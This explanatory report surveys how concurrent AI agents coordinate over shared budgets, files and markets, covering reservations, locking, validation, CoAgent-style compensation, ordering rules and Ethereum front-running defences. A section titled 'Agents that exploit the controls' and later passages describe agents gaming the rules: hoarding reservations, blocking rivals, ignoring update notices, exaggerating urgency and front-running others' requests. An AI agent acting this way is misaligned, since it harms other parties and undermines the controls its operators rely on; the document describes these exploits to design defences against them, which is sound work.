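Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two similar problems, detecting deadlocks and deleting stored objects that nothing uses. In a deadlock, programs wait for each other in a loop, so none can continue. Each machine stores part of the list of which programs are waiting for which, and the machines exchange their parts. A machine can report a deadlock as soon as it finds a loop, because information about more waiting programs won't make the loop disappear. But a machine with no record of an object being used can't safely delete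 it until it has received records from all the other machines, because one of them may show that the object is in use.

The proof follows the same reasoning. If the output only grows, machines that eventually receive the same facts end up with the same output. If a new fact could force a program to withdraw an answer, the program can't give a final answer until it has confirmed that no more facts are coming, which takes coordination. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof in both directions.

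In the shared budget, each agent could add its payment to a common list instead of overwriting the balance. The list would then show $1,400 of spending, whichever agent wrote first. If there are no refunds, "spending has passed $1,000" is a monotonic conclusion, because later payments can't make it false. An alarm for overspending therefore needs no coordination. But "there is still $700 left" is not monotonic, because a payment that hasn't arrived yet could make it false, so the list alone can't prevent overspending.

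Designers can often reduce how much of a system needs coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart that keeps added items and deleted items in separate lists. Both lists only grow, so the servers can receive the changes in any order. Checkout is harder because it would leave out any change that arrives late. In a later design, the checkout request names every earlier change, and each server waits until it has them all.

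Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to agents that planned trips using a shared notebook. With the notebook and an agent directing the discussion, 25% of plans met the requirements, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because agents only added to it. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare this notebook with one that agents could edit. The theorem also doesn't protect decisions that agents make too early, such as booking a hotel just before someone adds a note ruling it out.

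### Reserving an amount before reasoning

A reservation sets aside part of a shared amount before an agent starts to reason. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes system software for running agents, distinguishes this from a preliminary check. The check can reject a purchase that is too large, but it doesn't hold any money for the agent.

In the shared budget, A reserves $700 and the ledger then shows B the remaining $300. B can look for something cheaper or wait, instead of taking a minute to plan a purchase that can't go through. A releases the money if it drops its purchase, and the reservation expires if A crashes or forgets to release it. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, proposes temporary reservations like this, which the agent later confirms or gives up.

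The expiry time creates a new check-then-act gap. Suppose reservations last five minutes, but A takes six:

| Time | What happens | Valid reservation | Money in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | A reserves $700 | A's, version 1 | $1,000 |
| 5 min | A's reservation expires and B reserves $700 | B's, version 2 | $1,000 |
| 6 min | A pays $700 | B's, version 2 | $300 |

A's payment goes through if the payment tool checks only the account, which still holds $1,000. When B tries to pay, the tool may reject the payment despite B's valid reservation. If the tool accepts the reservation without rechecking the account, B's payment takes the budget $400 below zero.

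A version number prevents both outcomes. The ledger gives each reservation a new number and cancels it when the reservation expires. A's payment carries version 1, which is no longer valid, so the tool rejects the payment and A has to make a new reservation. The tool must check the number and make the payment in one indivisible step.

The software should attach the version number itself, because models sometimes get it wrong. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small models, and in many cases changed the data after the model had read it but before it acted. When the check used the version number that the model had written, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases. When it used the number that the software had recorded, none did. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes that number happened to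 match the new version, so the check passed. Larger models may copy version numbers more reliably, but it takes little work to avoid depending on that.

A reservation should also not expire once the payment has been sent. The software in *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount.

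Reservations are enough when agents compete for something they can specify in advance, such as money, machine time or an appointment. They are less useful for programming, where an agent often discovers which files it needs only as it works.

### Locking everything an agent uses

In two-phase locking, an agent reserves everything it reads or changes until it has finished. Several agents can usually read the same item at once, but an agent that wants to change it must wait until the others have released it.

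Suppose A locks the budget, reasons for a minute, pays and releases the lock. B then reads $300. The budget is safe, but B has waited a minute, and if ten agents had asked at once, the last would have waited nine. The agents can also deadlock. If A and B both take a read lock, each must wait for the other to release its lock before paying.

When Lyu and colleagues reran the two Kubernetes agents' job with locks, the agents deadlocked. Agent B tried to add its copy to the list of services, which agent A had locked, while A tried to repair the original service, which B had locked. After about 16 seconds, the software detected the deadlock, cancelled B's work and made B start again. The final result was correct, but the job took slightly longer than running the agents one after the other.

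Smaller locks reduce waiting. Yang and colleagues give the example of locking one function in a file instead of the whole file, which lets two agents edit different functions at the same time. But the software then has more locks to track.

Khan compared locking, snapshot isolation (the database setting that allows write skew), and no control in 900 sessions with GPT-4o. Locking eliminated every case of an agent finishing its work on an outdated value. Snapshot isolation missed three cases in a workload that sorted support tickets, because the agent read a ticket and passed it on without writing anything, so nothing triggered the check.

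But Khan's locking software silently dropped blocked actions instead of making agents wait. In a workload with an editor and a reviewer, the reviewer's update disappeared in every session under both methods, after the model had done the work. Someone who counted only stale reads would have called this a complete success. Khan recommends locking when wasted reasoning is a bigger loss than a missed contribution, but locking saves money only if the software gets the lock before it calls the model.

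Locks work best when agents know what they need to lock and hold the lock briefly. The payment tool could lock the budget just for the final check and payment, which takes milliseconds. This prevents an overspend, although B may still reason for a minute about money that A spends in the meantime.

### Working freely and checking at the end

In optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks and keep their changes private. Before publishing an agent's changes, the software checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, it discards the agent's changes and the agent starts again.

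S-Bus, the software that Khan built for shared documents, does this without asking agents what they read:

1. Each time an agent fetches a document, S-Bus records its version.
2. When the agent submits an update, S-Bus briefly blocks other updates and compares the recorded versions with the current ones.
3. If they all match, S-Bus saves the update.
4. If any document has changed, S-Bus rejects the update, and the agent has to read again and retry.

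In an example from Khan, two agents read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third agent then changes it to SQLite. S-Bus rejects the first two agents' updates, and they redo the work for SQLite. Without S-Bus's check, they would finish their work for the wrong database and see no error.

In the data-pipeline test from the earlier section, 92% of updates came from agents with outdated views. With the check on, none of 638 updates did. But S-Bus rejected about 14 to 16 updates per run, nearly one for each it accepted.

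S-Bus checks only what agents fetch through it, so reads that bypass it can still cause write skew. It also assumes that agents report version numbers honestly.

An agent may face repeated rejections. With 16 agents writing to one document, S-Bus rejected 85.6% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of success within K attempts is:

`1 − 0.856^K`

This gives 54% for the default limit of five attempts (Khan gives 47%, apparently by mistake). Reaching 95% takes about 20 attempts, or more if the conflicts come in bursts.

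The check can also make a jointly written document worse. In 180 runs where every agent wrote to the same document, a model judge found contradictions in all the documents produced with the check and in 85.6% of those produced without it. The check preserved every agent's contribution, including contributions that contradicted each other. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only when each agent writes its own document and reads the others'.

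Validation is enough when conflicts are rare and the work is easy to repeat. But an agent can lose an hour of work because of one small change to something it read.

### Working on copies and merging

Each agent can instead work on its own copy, and the software merges the copies when the agents finish. This suits code because ordinary tools can merge files and tests can check the result. In the experiment by Geng and Neubig, agents with separate workspaces outscored agents that shared one.

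A clean merge doesn't guarantee working code. In the earlier example of the renamed function, the two agents change different files, so the merge would succeed but the program would fail. Yang and colleagues suggest running tests before accepting a merge, which would catch this error if a test covers the new file. A second model could review the merge, but Lyu and colleagues argue that it usually fails to infer each agent's intent from the code alone.

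CRDTs are data structures that merge simultaneous changes automatically and give every copy the same result. They work well for independent additions. But Khan points out that if one agent writes "use PostgreSQL" and another writes "use DynamoDB", no merge can preserve both decisions. More broadly, Yang and colleagues note that all the copies can agree and still break a rule.

Merging is also impossible when agents can't work on private copies. An agent that repairs a running cluster has to change the real cluster to see whether the repair worked, and an agent can't copy a supplier's bank account.

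### Acting at once and repairing the damage

If agents have to change the real system immediately, the software can use compensation, which means undoing an action by running a prepared opposite action. CoAgent, the system built by Lyu and colleagues, combines this with a language model's ability to judge which parts of its work a change affects:

1. At launch, CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one at a time in that order.
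2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent includes changes by agents earlier in the order and hides changes by later ones.
3. Before an agent changes something, the tool saves whatever it would need to reverse the change. The change then takes effect immediately.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it.
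5. If two agents' changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent reverses the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and then reapplies the one it reversed. It skips this if the later change would simply overwrite the earlier one.
6. If an action can't be reversed, CoAgent holds it until every earlier agent has finished.

Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. If two agents notified each other, they could keep overturning each other's work forever. For example, if one agent must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x, each agent's change would prompt the other to make another.

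In the shared budget example, suppose A comes first. Both agents read $1,000, and B decides to spend $700. CoAgent holds B's payment because it can't reverse one. A then pays $700 and finishes, and B receives a notice that the balance is $300. B can now choose something cheaper without repeating its whole search.

On the Kubernetes cluster, CoAgent notified B of A's repair, and B replaced the faulty version in its copy and kept the rest. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change. With validation, B had to start again and lost about 32 seconds of work.

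Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Problems and costs | Time on the Kubernetes job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00 | no parallel work | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | correct in only 13% of trials | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Locking | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 s |
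| Validation | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | correctness within 5% of one at a time, and 1.15 times the tokens | 32.8 s |

Tokens are the units of text a model processes, so the number of tokens indicates the cost. CoAgent kept most of the speed of agents working without coordination and nearly all the correctness of agents working one at a time.

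Every pair of tasks in the test conflicted by design, which favours CoAgent. Locking and validation would do better where conflicts are rare. Each trial also had only two agents, so the results don't show how well CoAgent works when dozens of agents send each other notices.

CoAgent's guarantee depends on every action going through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and changes. General-purpose commands don't declare this, so CoAgent uses a separate agent to build suitable tools. In a test on 71 cluster tasks, that agent built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes could also undo them.

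### Agents that exploit the controls

The agents in these experiments had no reason to cheat. But an agent that works for one department may benefit from following the rules in a way that harms another department.

Serializability doesn't prevent this, because a serializable run can still favour the agent that goes first. CoAgent fixes the order at launch, so whoever controls the launch controls which agent has priority. It also holds B's payment until A finishes, so A could block B by never finishing. An operator would need a time limit on each agent and a fair rule for which goes first.

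An agent can also hoard reservations. Suppose A needs $700 but reserves the full $1,000 and renews the reservation every five minutes. The reservation never expires, and its version number is always valid. One remedy is to charge for unused reservations. At 1% of the unused amount per renewal, holding the extra $300 would cost A's department $3 each time, or $36 an hour. Limiting how much each department can reserve would also help. The limit should apply to the department rather than to each agent, because a department could get around a per-agent limit by starting more agents.

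Validation gives agents another way to block each other. If B keeps making trivial changes to a document that A has read, the software keeps rejecting A's work. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe, while a check on the conditions that mattered blocked none of them. A rival would find the second check harder to abuse, but it let through all five hazards that its stated conditions didn't cover.

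CoAgent relies on agents to judge notices correctly. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly decided that it didn't affect its task. These were honest mistakes by a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A stronger model may make fewer, but an agent that profits from ignoring notices could ignore every one. The payment tool should therefore enforce the spending limit itself and leave the agent to decide only how to change its plan.

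### Irreversible actions and different owners

Compensation can't always restore what was lost. If A gets a refund the next day, the money returns to the budget. But B may have cancelled its own purchase by then because the budget looked empty, and the item may now be out of stock. Holding every irreversible action until earlier agents finish avoids this, but it makes B wait.

Different owners make reversal harder still. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August, distinguish three settings:

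| Setting | Who can impose controls |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | that organisation |
| Several organisations follow shared rules | each organisation for its own agents, and the shared platform for dealings between them |
| Agents meet on the open internet | each organisation for its own agents, with only voluntary standards in common |

Only the first setting lets one operator install any of these methods across the whole system. A company can reverse an entry in its own ledger, but it needs the seller's cooperation to reverse a sale. Reid and colleagues point out that if the seller refuses, the company has to rely on a contract or the courts, which work far more slowly than agents do.

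In one of the report's hypothetical examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During the negotiation, which lasts several days, the company notices that it meant to authorise $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The example shows why checking for changes only within the company's own system comes too late once the seller has accepted.

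Agents with different owners may also exaggerate the urgency of their jobs to get more of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails here, because organisations that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend that the shared platform enforce prices, quotas or rationing. Their evidence includes GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

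For purchases, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before they commit, and that deals become final only after a clearance period. A person can still cancel during that period, which makes compensation possible again, but other agents must not treat the deal as final until the period ends. The platform also has to limit cancellations or charge for them, because an agent could otherwise order a supplier's entire stock to keep it from rivals, then cancel just before the deadline.

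## Choosing who goes first and what others may see

Suppose three agents each try to spend $400 from the shared $1,000 budget. The money covers only two purchases, so one agent has to go without. The agents could act in six orders, and each agent comes last in two. All six orders are serializable and leave an accurate ledger, so consistency alone doesn't determine which agent should go without.

The designer sets an ordering rule, which determines whose request takes effect first, and a disclosure rule, which determines who can see a request before it takes effect. Most of the evidence on both rules comes from blockchains, stock exchanges and economic theory, so it applies to AI agents largely by analogy.

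### First come, first served

The simplest ordering rule is to handle requests in the order they arrive. This adds no delay, and because the operator does not choose the order, it cannot sell priority or give it to its own agents. But the rule rewards speed, and if requests are free, it also rewards sending many of them.

Arrival order can also be ambiguous when several machines receive the requests. Canidio and Danos (2023), in *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, describe a method called Aequitas, which keeps one transaction ahead of another if enough machines saw it first. Majorities can contradict each other, however:

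| Machine | Arrived first | Arrived second | Arrived third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two of three machines record event A before B, two record B before C, and two record C before A, no single order agrees with all three majorities. The system then needs another rule to choose an order. A company whose agents all use one ledger avoids this problem but has to trust whoever runs the ledger's clock.

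### Paid priority

Under paid priority, the agents that bid the most go first. In the earlier example of three owners competing for two hours on a shared machine, finishing on time is worth $300 to A's owner, $200 to B's and $100 to C's. Suppose each owner submits a sealed bid, the two highest bidders get an hour each, and both pay the highest losing bid. Each owner then does best by bidding what an hour is worth to them, so A and B win and pay $100 each.

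| Owner | Random order | Paid priority, operator keeps the fees | Paid priority, owners share the fees equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | $200 | $200 | $267 |
| B's | $133 | $100 | $167 |
| C's | $67 | $0 | $67 |
| Total | $400 | $300 | $500 |

The two most valuable jobs now finish on time, which raises the value of the completed work from $400 to $500. But $200 of that goes to the operator, so the owners as a group are worse off than with a lottery. The operator also gains a reason to keep the machine scarce. Sharing the fees among the owners fixes both problems but gives C's owner a reason to overbid. Its losing bid sets the price, so it could bid $199, still lose, and nearly double its refund.

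Sealed bids need a closing time, which adds a delay. Open bidding on Ethereum had no such wait within a block, but it led to the bidding wars between bots described earlier. Mancino and Sevim's *SoK* lists congestion from failed attempts and higher fees for ordinary users among the side effects. Some bots also filled whole blocks to delay their competitors.

Charging for priority did not stop bots from flooding the network. *A²MM* (Zhou, Qin and Gervais, 2021) studied traders who act immediately after someone else's trade to profit from the price difference it leaves between two exchanges. It found that 88.8% of these follow-up trades came with a flood of network traffic. The paper proposes removing the profit opportunity by having the exchange make the follow-up trade itself, as part of the original one. In a replay of past trades between two exchanges, this cut the block space the trades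 used by about a third.

This idea could also work for a queue of agents. When an agent cancels its booking on a machine, the software can immediately give the booked hour to the next agent in line, instead of announcing a vacancy and letting the others race for it.

### Random order

A lottery collects requests for a fixed period and then orders them at random, so neither speed nor money gets a request an earlier place within that period. The drawback is the wait, which averages half the period if requests arrive evenly.

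The obvious way to cheat the lottery is to enter more than once. If A submits one request and B submits nine copies of its request, B comes first 90% of the time. The lottery should therefore give one ticket to each owner, not to each agent or request. The operator could also repeat the draw until a favourable order comes up, so it needs random numbers that it can't choose or discard.

A lottery doesn't stop an agent from reacting to what it sees. If B enters the lottery only because it noticed A's request, B still gets ahead of A half the time.

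### One price for a whole batch

A batch auction also collects requests for a fixed period, but it gives everyone the same price, so no request in the batch goes before another. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed batch auctions for stock exchanges, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange keeps orders hidden until the period ends, then finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer.

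In the earlier pool of 1,000 X and 1,000 Y, suppose the two buyers' payments of 100 Y each go into one batch. Their 200 Y raises the pool to 1,200 Y. It must keep 1,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 833.33 X, which leaves 166.67 X for the buyers to split:

| | First buyer | Second buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 90.91 X | 75.76 X | 166.67 X |
| In one batch | 83.33 X | 83.33 X | 166.67 X |

The total is the same, so batching removes the reward for speed without creating any value. A random order would also give each buyer 83.33 X on average, but batching gives each buyer exactly that amount every time.

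Speed still matters just before a batch closes. If news arrives at a random moment, a faster trader benefits only when there is enough time left for it to act but not for its slower rival. With a difference of d between their reaction times and a batch every T seconds, the chance of this is:

`d / T`

If two agents' reaction times differ by 6 seconds, batches one minute apart limit the faster agent's advantage to one case in ten. In the London share races, the differences were around 10 millionths of a second, so a batch every tenth of a second would limit the advantage to about one case in 10,000.

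Someone who can see into an open batch can still exploit it. Suppose an attacker notices a user's order for 100 Y and adds an identical one. The pool's price rises as it fills the batch, but both buyers pay the average, 1.2 Y for each X. The batch leaves the pool's price at 1.44, so the attacker can sell at a profit in the next batch:

| | Attacker buys just before the user | Attacker joins the user's batch |
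|---|---|---|
| User receives | 75.76 X | 83.33 X |
| Attacker's profit after selling | 18.03 Y | 9.09 Y |

Batching alone roughly halves this attacker's profit. Without the user's order, buying 100 Y worth and selling it back would earn nothing, so the remaining profit depends on knowing the order exists. This is why Budish and colleagues hide orders until the auction.

### Sealed commitments

A trader can hide an order without trusting the exchange by committing to it first and revealing it later. In the version that Canidio and Danos analyse, the process has four steps:

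1. The user joins the message to the address that will later send it, and runs both through a hash function. This produces a short code that anyone can check but nobody can feasibly work backwards from.
2. The user publishes the code.
3. Once the blockchain has recorded the code, the user sends the message itself.
4. The receiving program recalculates the code and acts only if it matches.

An attacker who sees the message in step 3 is too late to commit to a copy of it. Copying the code in step 2 doesn't help either, because the code works only for the original address. The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names for Ethereum addresses, uses a similar method to stop people from spotting an application for a valuable name and registering the name first.

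The attacker can still guess. In Canidio and Danos's model, a successful attack is worth P, a fast message costs f, and that message gets ahead of the user with probability q. Without commitments, attacking pays when:

`q × P > f`

Suppose P is $100, q is 80% and f is $5, so an attack earns $75 on average. If each commitment costs $1, the attacker could commit to every message the user might send, wait, and then reveal only the right one. This is profitable if there are fewer than 75 possible messages. The method therefore protects a secret answer or an unusual name well, but it does less for an ordinary trade, because the attacker may only need to prepare one order to buy and one to sell.

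Canidio and Danos show that commitments help honest users even when they don't stop every attack. Each attacker has to pay before knowing whether the attack will succeed, so fewer of them try and they spend less on outbidding each other. Commitments require a second message and add a delay. They also don't settle the order, since two honest users can both commit and then compete to reveal first.

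A user can also commit and then never reveal. An agent could commit to ten purchases, watch the market, and reveal only the one that turned out best. Canidio and Danos describe an earlier design, called submarine commitments, that penalises users who don't reveal. Requiring a deposit would penalise agents in the same way, but an honest agent that crashed before revealing would lose its deposit too.

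### What Ethereum adopted

Ethereum has kept paid priority and mostly changed who runs the auction and who can see the bids. Validators used to choose the contents of their own blocks. BlockEden.xyz's *Glamsterdam Slips* (2026) describes how validators that run software called MEV-Boost now leave that choice to a market of outside builders, with centralized relays in between. These validators no longer have to find profitable transaction orderings themselves, but the builder still chooses the order.

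The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, makes this separation part of Ethereum's own rules. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), it has been running on one test network since October 6 and will reach another on December 15. Developers have tentatively set its launch on the main network for January 26, 2027.

Many users now also avoid the public pool by sending their transactions privately to a third party, who can still see them. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, a plan for encrypting transactions, puts the share of users who do this at more than half. *Hegota Headliner*, which promotes a similar plan, warns that these trusted third parties keep gaining power. Both documents promote a solution and so may overstate the problem, but reliance on a trusted third party is built into the design of private channels. Canidio and Danos note that private channels also put the remaining public users at greater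 risk, because attackers can use the channels to pay validators directly.

Encryption would hide a transaction from everyone until its place in the order is fixed. In Shutter, a system that Canidio and Danos describe, a group of computers jointly creates the keys, users send encrypted transactions, and the group publishes the decryption key only after the order is set. If enough members secretly combined their keys, they could read the transactions early, so users have to trust them not to.

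Ethereum itself has not adopted encryption, and the main proposal, LUCID, is still a draft. Elowsson, Florentine and Ma (2026) designed it in *EIP-8184* to work with different kinds of encryption. *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* argues that this flexibility has serious drawbacks, although good enough shared-key encryption may not exist yet. The developers of Geth, a program for running Ethereum, opposed making LUCID a main feature of the Hegotá upgrade. In *h is for hardness*, they objected that every encrypted pool they knew of still leaked details such as a transaction's computing limit.

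An ordering rule is also of little use to someone whose transaction the builder leaves out. A proposed rule called FOCIL would let several validators list transactions that the next block must include, and other validators would reject a block that omitted them. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) named FOCIL as one of Hegotá's two main features. On December 3, developers agreed to drop it, though they still have to ratify the decision, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Unchained. They thought it too complex and wanted to focus on protection against quantum computers. Dropping FOCIL may also set back encryption, since the LUCID draft lists it as a requirement.

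### Whether extraction fell or moved

The published totals can't show whether these changes reduced extraction. Canidio and Danos cite one estimate of $18.41 million in front-running profits up to November 2020 and another of $174.34 million from sandwich attacks alone up to August 2021. The two studies used different methods and covered overlapping periods. The $233.8 million that Mancino and Sevim report for later years measures a different activity, but it shows that large profits continued after outside builders took over.

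There is better evidence that profit shifted from traders to miners after private bidding became common. We would expect this from the machine example, since an auction for first place transfers the profit from going first to whoever sells the place.

Hiding transactions could also remove some payments that help users. Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in a different survey also called *SoK*, argues that current encryption proposals would block the auctions in which traders pay users for the chance to act on their transactions within the same block. Passerat-Palmbach works at Flashbots, which has an interest in such auctions, but the objection is reasonable because traders can't bid for an opportunity they can't see.

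### Rules for a queue, a budget and a marketplace

Agents that share a job queue often don't need to bid. In the merge-queue experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, teams came close to the best possible result once they had a lead and clear rules about priority. The task specified those priorities. Owners who declare their own have a reason to exaggerate, so the operator then needs a price, a quota or a lottery.

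A shared budget is harder to batch than a currency pool, because purchases often can't be split. If A and B each request $700 from the $1,000 and the software divides it in proportion, both get $500 and neither can make its purchase. B could also raise its request to $1,400, which would increase its share to $667 and cut A's to $333. First come, first served with reservations is simpler. If speed then becomes a problem, the software can collect requests for a minute and draw lots between owners.

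In a marketplace, batches suit interchangeable goods such as computing time, while sealed offers suit jobs where each supplier proposes something different. The operator should open all the offers together and show them to the buying agent in random order, because some small models choosing from a list of hotels almost always picked the first. Publishing the losing offers afterwards can help a cartel check whether its members kept to an agreed price.

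The operator can protect against exclusion in all three by giving every request a numbered receipt. A reviewer then compares the owners' receipts with the requests the software processed. Unlike FOCIL, this check finds omissions only after they happen, but that is enough when the operator can still correct the result.

### A waiting period before accepting an offer

A minimum waiting period could reduce the large advantage that the first offer had in *Magentic Marketplace*, but that experiment did not test one.

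Suppose three suppliers answer after 5, 20 and 50 seconds with prices of $100, $90 and $80. An agent that takes the first offer pays $100. If the payment tool blocks all offers from being accepted during the first minute, the agent can compare all three and pay $80. The tool should enforce the wait because an agent that tends to rush could ignore an instruction to wait.

The wait has to be long enough for slower suppliers to reply. Past response times can guide its length, but a supplier that benefits from a short wait could answer early to bring it down. Offers must also stay valid until the agent has chosen, or the wait will produce stale reads. If suppliers can see each other's offers, one could wait until the last second and bid $79, so the offers should stay sealed until the minute is over.

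An operator could test the rule by running the same market with and without the wait and comparing what customers pay and how many purchases fail. An agent may still favour the offer that arrived first if it can see the arrival times, so one version of the test should remove them.

### Hiding actions without causing collisions

Agents that can't see each other's plans may duplicate work. The compiler agents in Carlini's experiment all fixed the same bug, and two purchasing agents with sealed orders could each buy a printer for the same office. Showing every plan would help prevent this, but it would also let a rival act on what it sees.

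Much of the conflict disappears if the system reveals an action as soon as its place in the order is fixed, and not before. For example, A can send a sealed request to reserve $700. Once the ledger grants it, B sees that $300 remains and can change its plans, but can no longer take the money first. A short reservation for a printer or a file works the same way, provided agents can't hoard reservations.

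Securing A's place in the ledger doesn't protect A elsewhere. If A's reservation names a supplier with one printer left, B could buy that printer with money from another account. The ledger should therefore show the amount and expiry time but withhold the supplier and price. The two agents might still choose the same printer, so the software that holds both orders should check for duplicates and tell only the second agent to stop.

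The designer can compare the average costs of hiding and showing a detail. If hiding it leads to a duplicate $200 purchase 5% of the time, hiding it costs an average of $10 per purchase. If showing it lets a rival take $50 in 10% of cases, showing it costs an average of $5, so showing it is cheaper. For a code repository owned by one team, showing everything is usually right, because duplicated work is wasteful and nobody gains by acting first. For bids between companies, hiding details is more likely to be right.

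Whatever the rule, a reviewer can check whether agents are using what they see to get ahead. Canidio and Danos define an attack as a request that its sender could not have made without seeing the victim's, whereas an honest competitor would have made its request anyway. The logs can look identical in both cases, so the reviewer can rerun B several times with A's pending requests visible and several times with them hidden. If B tries to buy the same item equally often, it is probably an ordinary competitor. If B tries only when it can see A's request, it is either copying A or front-running A, and the disclosure rule needs to change.
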